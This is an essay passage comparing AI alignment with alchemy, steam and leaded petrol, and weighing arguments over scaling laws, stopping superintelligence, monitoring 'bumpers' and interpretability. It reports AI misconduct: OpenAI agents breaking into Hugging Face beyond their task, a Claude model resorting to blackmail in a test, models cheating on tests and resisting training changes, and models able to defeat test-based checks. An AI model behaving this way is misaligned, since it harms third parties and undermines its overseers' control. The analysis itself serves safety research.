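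The best-known law in the collection is the scaling law, which forecasts a model's loss. If a model gives probability *p* to the fragment of text that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. Developers average this loss over a lot of text that the model has not seen.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

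loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of text fragments it trains on. The 1.69 stands for the part of language that no model could predict. Each row of the table below has ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text as the row above, which takes about a hundred times as much computing.

| Parameters | Text fragments | Operations | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right fragment |
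|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 16.5% |

Later researchers have revised the constants, and better training methods change them, but the pattern holds over a huge range. A company can therefore forecast the loss of an expensive model from several cheap ones, whereas few engineers in 1712 could have forecast anything about an engine a million times larger.

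A forecast of a model's loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, a version with 13 billion parameters got less than 10 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent right. The loss had fallen smoothly between the two and gave no sign of the jump in arithmetic.

Some of these jumps result partly from how people score models. Suppose an answer has ten steps and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If it improves steadily to 90 per cent per step, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Scoring each step separately would show steady improvement with no jump. This is a good reason to measure small steps, but doing so helps only people who already know which ability to look for.

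Average loss also barely reflects rare skills. Suppose knowledge of how to attack a power grid affects one text fragment in 100,000, and a model becomes so much better at those fragments that its loss on them falls by 2. Its average loss would fall by only 0.00002, too little to show in the table. Training after the prediction stage further weakens the connection between loss and ability, because it adds abilities that the forecast does not cover.

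No one can yet derive the scaling law's two exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, from the nature of the data or the network, and Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, was once in a similar position, since engineers used it long before anyone explained it with molecules. But Boyle's law described pressure, which was what burst boilers, whereas the scaling law makes it easy to forecast a model's loss when the danger comes from its abilities.

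### What kind of rigour is missing?

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind asks why AI researchers are called alchemists when doctors, who prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, are not. He gives two reasons. First, a doctor can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the organ, but a researcher who gets a strange answer from a model often can't tell whether to look at the training data, the training process or a group of artificial neurons. Second, an electron can be described by its mass and charge, but a part of a neural network, such as a list of several thousand numbers, has no obvious description.

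Nguyen separates three kinds of rigour. Conceptual rigour means clear terms, epistemic rigour means scientific understanding, and operational rigour means making things work reliably. Symbolic AI was well understood, because anyone could follow its rules, but it worked badly. Modern AI has the reverse problem. Developers measure performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and then train towards a better score. This rapid trial and error can go on day and night in AI, whereas ethics forbids it on patients in medicine. Nguyen concludes that testing takes the place of understanding in AI.

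Testing can substitute for understanding only while the test resembles the real task. Image classifiers, for example, recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, because most of the cows in their training pictures stood on grass. Testing on more pictures of the same kind would not have revealed this, but someone who understood what the network was responding to would have predicted it.

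Newcomen's pumps and the alchemists' acids were reliable without coming from theory, so Nguyen is too generous to the older sciences when he writes that reliable technology typically comes from theory. But his distinction between abilities and alignment helps with LeCun's argument. Developers can improve a model's abilities through operational rigour alone, because they only have to find one method that succeeds. Alignment also concerns what a system must never do, including in situations that nobody has tested, so Nguyen thinks it depends much more on clear concepts and understanding. Some critics call alignment research itself alchemy.

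### Money, tests or patience

LeCun's reading supports patience, because if theory normally follows practice, a government that held AI back until someone could explain it would give up real benefits, as researchers did when they dropped neural networks. The argument is good for applications whose failures are small and visible, such as sorting photographs, and Rahimi likewise made an exception for photo-sharing services. It is weak for a system whose first serious failure could be very large, since the steam engine's success depended on people surviving the explosions and learning from them.

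Rahimi's argument, like that of Simon and colleagues, is a reason to spend public money on basic science. Companies will probably pay for research into laws that save them computing, such as those for the learning rate. They have less reason to pay for experiments that explain a failure all their competitors share, or to publish what they find. Frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret, as the alchemists did, so outsiders cannot always check why a result came out as it did. The weakness of this policy is that it is slow. Simon and colleagues hope to see their ten open problems solved within the next decade, but more capable models will arrive well before then.

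The steamboat laws are a useful precedent because they show that stricter testing doesn't have to wait for a theory. Regulators could require developers to remove the parts of a safety method one at a time to show which ones make it effective, and to report results on individual steps of a task so that a new ability is visible before it is complete. But the boiler inspectors of 1852 knew what to measure because publicly funded research at the Franklin Institute had found what made boilers burst. AI inspectors will need the same help, so the best use of research money may be to look for a quantity that rises before a model becomes dangerous.

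## AI alignment as alchemy, and the case for stopping

Ali Rahimi called machine learning alchemy because he wanted his colleagues to run better experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the word to alignment research and conclude that people should stop trying to build superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Its eleventh chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, explains why they think the AI companies' plans to prevent this will fail.

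Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers solve a hard problem only when they have a mature theory of it, or when they can fail many times and learn from the failures.
2. Nobody has a mature theory of how to align a superintelligence.
3. The first serious failure with a superintelligence may kill everyone, so nobody would be left to learn from it.
4. Anyone who built one now would therefore very probably fail to align it, so nobody should build one.

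The conclusion also depends on their claim, defended elsewhere in the book, that a misaligned superintelligence would have aims incompatible with human survival and would be able to achieve them.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes three comparisons used to argue that alignment is hard. Engineers often discover a space probe's defects only after launch, when they can't reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. A computer's defences have to hold against an intelligent attacker, and with alignment, that attacker might be the AI itself.

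### Six recipes for gold

Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemy to support the second premise. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine alchemists in the year 1100 with six plans for turning lead into gold. All six rely on the same false idea of what a metal is, so having six is no better than having one. An outsider who didn't know this might assume that at least one plan had a chance. If each had an independent one-in-five chance, the odds that at least one would work would be 74 per cent.

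The physics alchemists needed to turn lead into gold did not exist yet. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so three have to be removed. In a furnace at 1,500°C, an atom has about 0.2 electronvolts of energy, but pulling one proton out of a lead nucleus takes about eight million. No change to the recipe could have made up the difference. Physicists at CERN turn lead into gold when lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light, but between 2015 and 2018 they made only about 29 trillionths of a gram.

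Yudkowsky and Soares also fault all the companies' plans for lacking a theory of how an AI's aims will change as it becomes more capable. The plans rely instead on measuring what the AI does, on alignment turning out to be easy, or on getting AI to do the difficult parts. They write that such plans "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem", a line from the book quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*.

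The example of gold suits the case for stopping because trying to make it was the alchemists' most famous failure. Yet alchemists also purified gold with antimony ore and made useful acids, with no better theory. The comparison shows that a missing theory can make every plan fail at once, but we would need evidence about AI to conclude that alignment is more like making gold than purifying it.

### Learning to fly without a theory

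Many people doubt that alignment needs a theory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later argued for a government AI project, wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition. He expected alignment to progress the same way.

Soares published an early version of the argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). One reader objected that people misremember the Wright brothers as having solved steering before they worked on power. According to the reader, the brothers kept improving their gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamic data was wrong, collected their own, and could solve steering only once they had a glider good enough to steer. If AI is similar, researchers may have to build more capable systems to find out how to control them.

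These examples are consistent with the first premise, because a glider crash hurt only the pilot. But the premise is too strict, because a partial theory can be enough if the task is close to what people have already tested. Soares concedes this with the example of Newton's mechanics, which is good enough to put a satellite into orbit but would fail for a payload travelling near the speed of light. How good a theory of alignment has to be therefore depends on how different a superintelligence will be from the systems researchers can study safely.

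### Guzey's evidence that chemistry had begun

The writer Alexey Guzey argued in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* (2023) that the field was starting to develop a theory. He had long thought it was stuck, and he changed his mind mainly because of one paper, by Collin Burns and colleagues, on how to detect what a language model represents as true, as distinct from what it outputs.

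Burns's group gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the numbers inside the network. They then trained a small program, called a probe, to turn those numbers into a probability that the answer was true. If *p* is the probability for "yes" and *q* the probability for "no", the probe had to make this as small as possible:

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

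The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part stops the probe from answering 50 per cent to everything. Nobody had to tell the probe which answers were correct. This excited Guzey because people may not know the correct answers when they supervise an AI smarter than themselves. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

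About a year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many things besides truth satisfy the formula. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed". A probe that outputs "yes" for every banana question and "no" for every shed question gets a perfect score of zero. When they tried this, the method often learned to distinguish the two words. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to predict Alice's opinion. The probe was finding whatever stood out most in the network, which was only sometimes the truth.

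Guzey's main piece of evidence has therefore not held up well. But the discovery of the mistake supports him a little, because Burns's group had described their method exactly enough for strangers to find it, which readers of the grey wolf recipe could not do. Guzey also admitted that he didn't know whether the change was happening yet, since people can tell alchemy from early chemistry only in retrospect.

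### Alignment's phlogiston

Eleni Angelou asked what discovery would mark alignment's change from alchemy to a science in *Alignment's phlogiston*, a post she called a quick and dirty reaction. She suggested that alignment researchers might first need their own phlogiston, a flawed concept that would bring them closer to their equivalent of oxygen. One reader replied that chemistry became a science with the composition of air, oxidation and the conservation of mass, and wondered whether there might be some "conservation of interpretability".

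The idea of a "goal" may turn out to be like phlogiston, a useful name for something that works quite differently. It connects several things models do, such as cheating on tests, hiding the cheating and resisting changes to their training, and it helps researchers decide what to test next. But nobody can locate and measure a goal inside a frontier model.

Lavoisier's balance is probably a better guide than any single discovery, because chemists could use it to find their errors. Soares proposed a comparable standard in 2023. In a mature field, he wrote, researchers would predict a model's strange failures before anyone observed them, and different teams would have competing accounts of how AI would behave at larger scale. He thought the field mostly lacked that kind of understanding.

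### Soldiers who might stage a coup

In *IABIED* (2025), named after the initials of the book's title, Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, likens alignment to creating an army that won't stage a coup, which he thinks is a better comparison than making gold. Alchemists failed every time, whereas tests give fairly promising evidence that soldiers will usually obey, and it is no great mystery why they sometimes don't. The hard part is knowing whether they will still obey in a situation they have never faced.

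This better describes present models, which usually do what people ask, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Governments also have advantages over soldiers that they may not have over a superintelligence. Soldiers have families in the country, can't copy themselves, and have to plot with other people who may talk.

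Soares uses a very similar analogy. Suppose a country is considering making a man called Bob its dictator, and first tests him as pretend dictator of a small town. Bob's good behaviour there is poor evidence of how he would rule the country, because the townspeople can still throw him out. McCluskey and Soares agree about which test matters but disagree about how far anyone can prepare for it. McCluskey is about 75 per cent confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely. On that view, the remaining work is mostly verification, and nobody has to wait for an equivalent of nuclear physics.

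Countries also survive coups, and governments have learned from them how to make the next one harder. The third premise is about whether the same is true of AI.

### Parables in place of evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more hostile criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with stories. Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on why AI would develop the wrong aims has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real models.

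The book's supplement lists real cases, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and humanlike, so it does not support the idea that AI has alien desires. They ask for a theory whose predictions about today's models could turn out to be wrong, not for evidence about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

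That demand is fair, and the alchemy analogy can't meet it, because the failures of medieval alchemists aren't evidence about neural networks. But the argument about immaturity doesn't require the book's full theory, only that developers can't yet predict what goals their models will have or how they will act in new situations. Giving a superintelligence human desires wouldn't make it safe either, because a single person with that much power could be dangerous too.

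One prediction in the book has fared reasonably well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants success. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, one of them noted that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations*. It then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The excuse sounds human, as Barnett and his colleagues would expect, but the agent still put success ahead of the limits people had set. However, this is a single case of an agent trying to finish a task, which is very different from a plan to kill everyone.

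### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into two periods. In the first, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. In the second, it could do both, so whatever the engineers learned earlier has to work the first time.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to shut down easily but still couldn't conquer the world. AI systems may spend a long time in a similar middle range, where they can cause trouble but people can correct them. Language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Kraus also doubts there will be a clean break and thinks each generation of AI might help align the next.

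Researchers can learn from small failures. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed the coin. It had learned the wrong goal, and the researchers discovered this without causing any harm.

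Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the supplement's analogy of dragons that will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and his colleagues object that nobody can learn anything from the growth of imaginary animals. But the analogy illustrates a real difficulty. Gradual progress helps only if the problems show at each stage. Unlike the AI in the video game, which did not detect that it was being tested, a model that can tell a test from a real opportunity might behave well until the opportunity comes.

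Developers may also see a warning and carry on. The supplement gives the example of OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible and relied on sensors to warn of damage to the hull. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that the hull could fail within milliseconds, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

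Yudkowsky and Soares blame the lack of a mature theory of such hulls, but they also say that outside experts had guessed the problem in advance. OceanGate's managers could have listened to Lochridge. The story is better evidence that companies ignore warnings than that nobody could have understood the danger. The natural remedy for ignored warnings is an inspector with the power to stop the dives.

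An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog accepts that developers lack a theory and proposes that they keep building without one. Developers would surround each model with "bumpers", separate checks that should catch a misaligned model so that they can go back and try again. The essay concedes that this approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. Its author thinks about half a dozen bumpers could be enough, because no model of the relevant ability would get past all of them.

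How much protection six checks give depends on how they fail. Suppose each has a two-in-three chance of still working on a much more capable model:

| How the six checks work together | Chance that the protection holds |
|---|---|
| All six have to work | 9% |
| One is enough, and they fail independently | 99.9% |
| One is enough, but whatever defeats one defeats all | 67% |

The bumpers proposal needs something close to the middle row. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the bottom row at best, since a model that can tell when it is being tested could defeat every check that relies on testing, much as one mistake about metals defeated all six recipes. The bumpers essay warns that some misaligned models would try to subvert the bumpers, and that reusing the same tests favours models that happen to pass them. Developers could reduce the second danger by keeping some tests in reserve and never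 training against them.

### What AI can do for alignment in 2026

The companies' best hope may be that AI will turn alignment into a mature science faster than people could. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one.

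*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the best evidence so far against the first reason. In the study, AI agents invented training methods and data for small open models to reduce ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods substantially reduced all ten failures without much loss of general ability, and beat ideas from experienced researchers. The improvements also showed up on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

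These results are encouraging for measurement, and those on the larger models are a modest success at prediction. But a model a hundred times larger is three such steps away, and nobody has shown that the improvement would last through all three. The agents also didn't have to explain anything. They searched for whatever raised the score, as a dyer might try one mixture after another. Strikingly, starting from the experienced researchers' ideas did not help them. This may be because the agents are very good, or because experience in this field is not yet much help in predicting what will work.

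Research also involves deciding what to try before any score is available, and AI seems weaker at that. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, using only literature up to 2025, and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the published work but rarely the same concrete approaches.

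In a blind comparison, experts thought the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in their chance of success. This makes it harder to choose between proposals, because a well-presented one may still be unlikely to succeed.

Expert opinion is a weak guide in an immature field. The alchemists of 1100 might have agreed on the most promising recipe and still been wrong. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem because a test settled each question. Nobody has a test for whether a method will work on a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares's second reason still holds on this point.

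### Looking inside, and still not knowing why

Interpretability could provide what those tests lack if it let researchers read a model's aims directly. By September 2026 every leading AI company had an interpretability team, and Google DeepMind had released a large set of free tools that it compares to a microscope. Axios reports that DeepMind researchers are looking for differences between the reasoning a model gives and what happens inside it.

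These tools have improved measurement and sometimes help explain a particular answer, but they haven't yet let anyone predict how the next model will behave. That month Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that checking models for misalignment was "starting to get really hard" and that researchers would need new techniques to keep up. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they described the agents as often unreliable.

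The break-in also shows that measuring what a model does is easier than explaining it. Investigators could see from an agent's reasoning that it recognized it was exceeding its task. It is harder to establish why the agent carried on, because a model's stated reasons may not match what is going on inside it.

The remedy would depend on why the agents acted as they did. Clearer instructions might be enough if the agents were only too persistent, but they might ignore those instructions too if training had taught them to put success above any limit.

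Developers are in a better position than Yudkowsky and Soares allow when they say that experts could not work out afterwards what an AI had been thinking. A developer can run the same agent thousands of times, which engineers can't do with a lost submersible, and can change one word of its instructions to see whether it still does the same thing. The Franklin Institute used much the same method to find out why boilers burst. The method works as long as the agent behaves the same when it suspects it is being tested.

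### Stop, study or keep building

People draw three policies from the comparison with alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Soares argued in 2023 that a pause for more alignment research would not be enough, because understanding a model well enough to align it also shows people how to make it more powerful, probably before they can align it. He also doubted that officials could tell a real solution from a false one when every company claimed to have one.

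His second point is also a problem for a halt, because someone would have to decide when it was safe to end it. Soares would rather look for another route, such as copying human minds onto computers, which could take decades. McCluskey is mildly pessimistic about anyone enforcing a shutdown for that long. He agrees that it would be unacceptably risky for people to build superintelligence unaided, but he would use AI that is very good at prediction and weak at pursuing goals to work out which methods are safe.

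If alignment is alchemy on its way to becoming chemistry, as Guzey hoped, the natural policy is more research funding. The history suggests that this can work but can be slow, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed (2026). Money also doesn't guarantee good feedback. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* points out that a chemist can do useful work without asking why chemistry matters, because experiments show what is true. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether a project has brought them closer to their aim.

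Barnett and his colleagues would keep building and fix problems as they appear. The bumpers proposal is a more cautious version of the same policy. It makes good use of the one thing alignment research now does well, reducing measurable failures.

The choice between these policies depends on whether people can survive AI failures and learn from them. *IABIED Book Review* bases the choice on the difficulty of alignment, with stopping the right policy if it is very hard and building the right one if it is easy. Difficulty alone can't settle the matter, because flying was also very hard and people learned it by crashing. If people can survive the failures and learn from them, a halt would throw away the best source of knowledge, and even a field as immature as alchemy could improve. If the first serious failure is final, more testing of weaker systems helps only as far as its lessons carry over,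 and research has to come before building.

The answer may depend on how capable the AI is. People have survived every AI failure so far, which favours continued testing of systems like today's but is little evidence about a system that could resist correction. Irving thinks the companies' plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they would still work as AI moves from human level to superintelligence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* makes the related point that even slightly different accounts of how AI might take over lead to quite different policies.

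Developers can check now whether they are learning to understand their models, which is easier than checking whether humanity would survive more capable ones. Before releasing a model for wider use, a company could write down how it expects the model to misbehave and let outsiders compare the list with what happens. Regulators could also require the company to explain each serious failure before training a more capable model. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen its security. Such a rule would also have required OpenAI to explain why its agents went beyond their task.

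## Leaded petrol, dynamite and mustard gas

If a company must explain each serious AI failure before it trains a more capable model, it bears the burden of showing that continuing is safe. For most of the twentieth century, chemical companies worked under the opposite rule: they could sell a new substance until somebody else showed that it was harmful. Under that rule, Americans burned leaded petrol for about sixty years.

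Andrew Miller's essay *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024, republished in the newsletter Changing Lanes in 2026) uses three chemical products to classify the dangers of AI. Mustard gas was a weapon with no other use. Dynamite was a tool that people also used as a weapon. Leaded petrol was a useful product that poisoned people as a side effect. Miller thinks a given AI system could resemble any of the three, and he recommends a different policy for each.

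### Mustard gas and its treaties

In Miller's account, a laboratory accident in Berlin drew attention to mustard gas in 1913, armies used it in 1917, and the world outlawed chemical weapons in 1925. Miller therefore wants governments to start work on an agreement against dangerous AI. Such an agreement looks quite achievable, given that the ban on chemical weapons came twelve years after the accident.

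Mustard gas was banned slowly. Chemists had described the blisters it causes as early as 1860, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of chemical weapons in war. Countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy had ratified the protocol before it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq had joined it long before it used the gas against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned possession and introduced inspections, took effect in 1997, 80 years after the first mustard gas attack.

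Even mustard gas is related to useful drugs. In 1942 doctors at Yale gave a cancer patient nitrogen mustard, a close chemical relative, and drugs of this family are still in use. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. A country may keep small amounts of a toxic chemical for medicine or research, but it could not justify a hundred tonnes. This approach would suit an AI model trained only to design nerve agents, but not a general model that can design both drugs and poisons, because an inspector would have no suspicious quantity to find.

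### Dynamite

Nitroglycerine explodes when jolted. Alfred Nobel found that mixing it with a porous earth made it safe to carry, and he patented the mixture as dynamite in 1867. Miller writes that the Prussians used it to destroy French fortifications in 1870, while the French went without because their government was slow to license production. Miller concludes that people who defend against attacks need access to powerful AI too.

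The Franco-Prussian War is a weak example of dynamite's military importance, because historians mostly attribute Prussia's victory to faster mobilisation, better artillery and French mistakes. Dynamite was also too sensitive to fire from an ordinary gun. It made more difference to people without an army, such as the Irish republicans who bombed government buildings and railway stations in London in the 1880s.

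Governments responded by controlling who could make, store and carry explosives. In April 1883 the British Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act in a single day. It requires anyone who has explosives in suspicious circumstances to prove a lawful purpose. Quarries and railway builders kept using dynamite. Miller's advice suits computer security, where defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, but the history of dynamite supports licensing at least as well as it supports wide access.

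### A penny's worth of lead

An engine gets more work from its fuel if it squeezes the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark. If it squeezes too hard, part of the mixture explodes by itself, which drivers hear as a knock. General Motors (GM) wanted an additive to prevent this, and on 9 December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol was enough. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that a penny's worth would treat a gallon. Midgley later calculated that GM could earn about $36 million a year from the additive. The company called the product "Ethyl" and left out the word "lead".

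People had known since antiquity that lead is poisonous. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The surgeon general asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered the danger. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes Midgley's reply that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began about five weeks after his reply, on 2 February 1923.

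GM paid the government's Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The contract let the company's side review and approve drafts, and officials agreed to write "ethyl" instead of "lead". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, refused to do research on such terms. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, later pointed out that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

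In late October 1924, men who made the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within about a week. A supervisor said the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. Workers at a DuPont plant called their building the "house of butterflies" because so many of them saw imaginary insects. Needleman and Gee count at least 11 deaths at three sites, and Kovarik counts at least 19. The Bureau of Mines published its reassuring results on 31 October, but New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey still banned sales.

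### Seven hours in Washington

The surgeon general called more than a hundred people to a conference on 20 May 1925. The companies argued that deaths in a factory did not show that diluted lead in the street was dangerous. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, said that 27 months of sales would have revealed any poisoning. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. A week earlier, he had privately expressed concern about the additive.

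A doctor who had treated the workers wanted Ethyl off the market until someone proved it was not poisonous. Frank Howard of Ethyl answered that health experts had only one problem to think about, while industry had to consider the nation's progress. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed.

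The organisers had expected the meeting to last several days, partly so they could hear about other additives, but they closed it after less than seven hours. The companies maintained that no other additive would work. Midgley knew that alcohol did, because in 1921 he had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol. Kovarik (2003) calculates that a pint and a half of alcohol in a gallon prevents engine knock about as well as three grams of tetraethyl lead.

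It was reasonable to ask what alcohol would cost, and estimates differed widely. The Ford Motor Company reported that it cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol needed to replace nearly a fifth of the petrol in a gallon of fuel would have cost two to four cents. Midgley had put alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, or nearly 38 cents per gallon of blended fuel. Miller adds that GM could not have patented alcohol. Some other substitutes for lead were dangerous too. Benzene, which several companies already blended into petrol, causes cancer.

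Ethyl suspended sales while a panel of six medical experts studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage and factory workers, for seven months. One panel member, Reid Hunt, estimated that street air would contain about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. He relied on a company test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Government scientists who measured the air in three cities around 1961 found at least 70 times as much.

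In January 1926 the panel reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The investigation did lapse, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and GM conducted and paid for all the research on the additive.

### Kehoe's rule and Patterson's measurements

Most of this research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the lead-additive companies had paid to set up. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes Kehoe's rule that the industry would regulate itself until critics produced hard evidence of harm. But Kehoe and his sponsors controlled nearly all the research that could have produced such evidence.

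Kehoe's studies also could not have found the harm. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with other men in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural. After critics objected that all the men had been exposed, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. They had lead in their bodies too, which he took as proof that people had always carried it. He set the danger threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which a doctor could see symptoms.

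Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), began studying lead pollution by accident. Uranium decays into lead, so Patterson measured lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating the samples. He learned to keep it out, then looked for the natural level of lead in ancient ice, deep ocean water and mummies.

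In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. According to Caltech, he estimated that modern Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. Needleman and Gee put his group's estimate at about 600 times. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant", and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry.

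Public money for research on lead's effects on children became available in the 1970s. Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the history with Gee, collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead had lower IQs, by about five points on average. The industry called this difference small. But if a population's average IQ falls from 100 to 95 and the usual spread stays the same, the share of people below 70 rises from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent, or about 25,000 more children with a severe disability in every million.

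### How the lead came out

Leaded petrol was phased out only partly because of concern for children's health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and GM decided to meet the limits with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now wanted unleaded fuel.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in December 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and a panel of judges threw the order out. In 1976 the full appeals court restored it and ruled that the agency could act before anyone had proved actual harm, so Kehoe's rule no longer applied to petrol.

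| | Mid-1970s | Mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in a gallon of US petrol | Up to 2.2 grams on average | Almost none, and none for road vehicles from 1996 |
| Average blood lead in young children (micrograms per decilitre) | 16.5 | 3.6 |

Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Manufacturers also took lead out of food cans and paint in these years, but petrol accounted for a large part of the fall in blood lead. The average child in 1976 had nearly five times the 3.5 micrograms per decilitre that American health officials now treat as high. Needleman writes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. Europe banned most leaded petrol in 2000, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. The World Bank estimated that the health-care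 savings were more than ten times the cost of switching.

### Does AI have the same causes of delay?

The argument is that harms from AI could also go uncorrected for decades, despite experts' warnings, if the product makes money, the seller controls the research, and critics have to prove harm. Miller concludes that people who warn about AI deserve at least as much attention as those who insist there is no risk.

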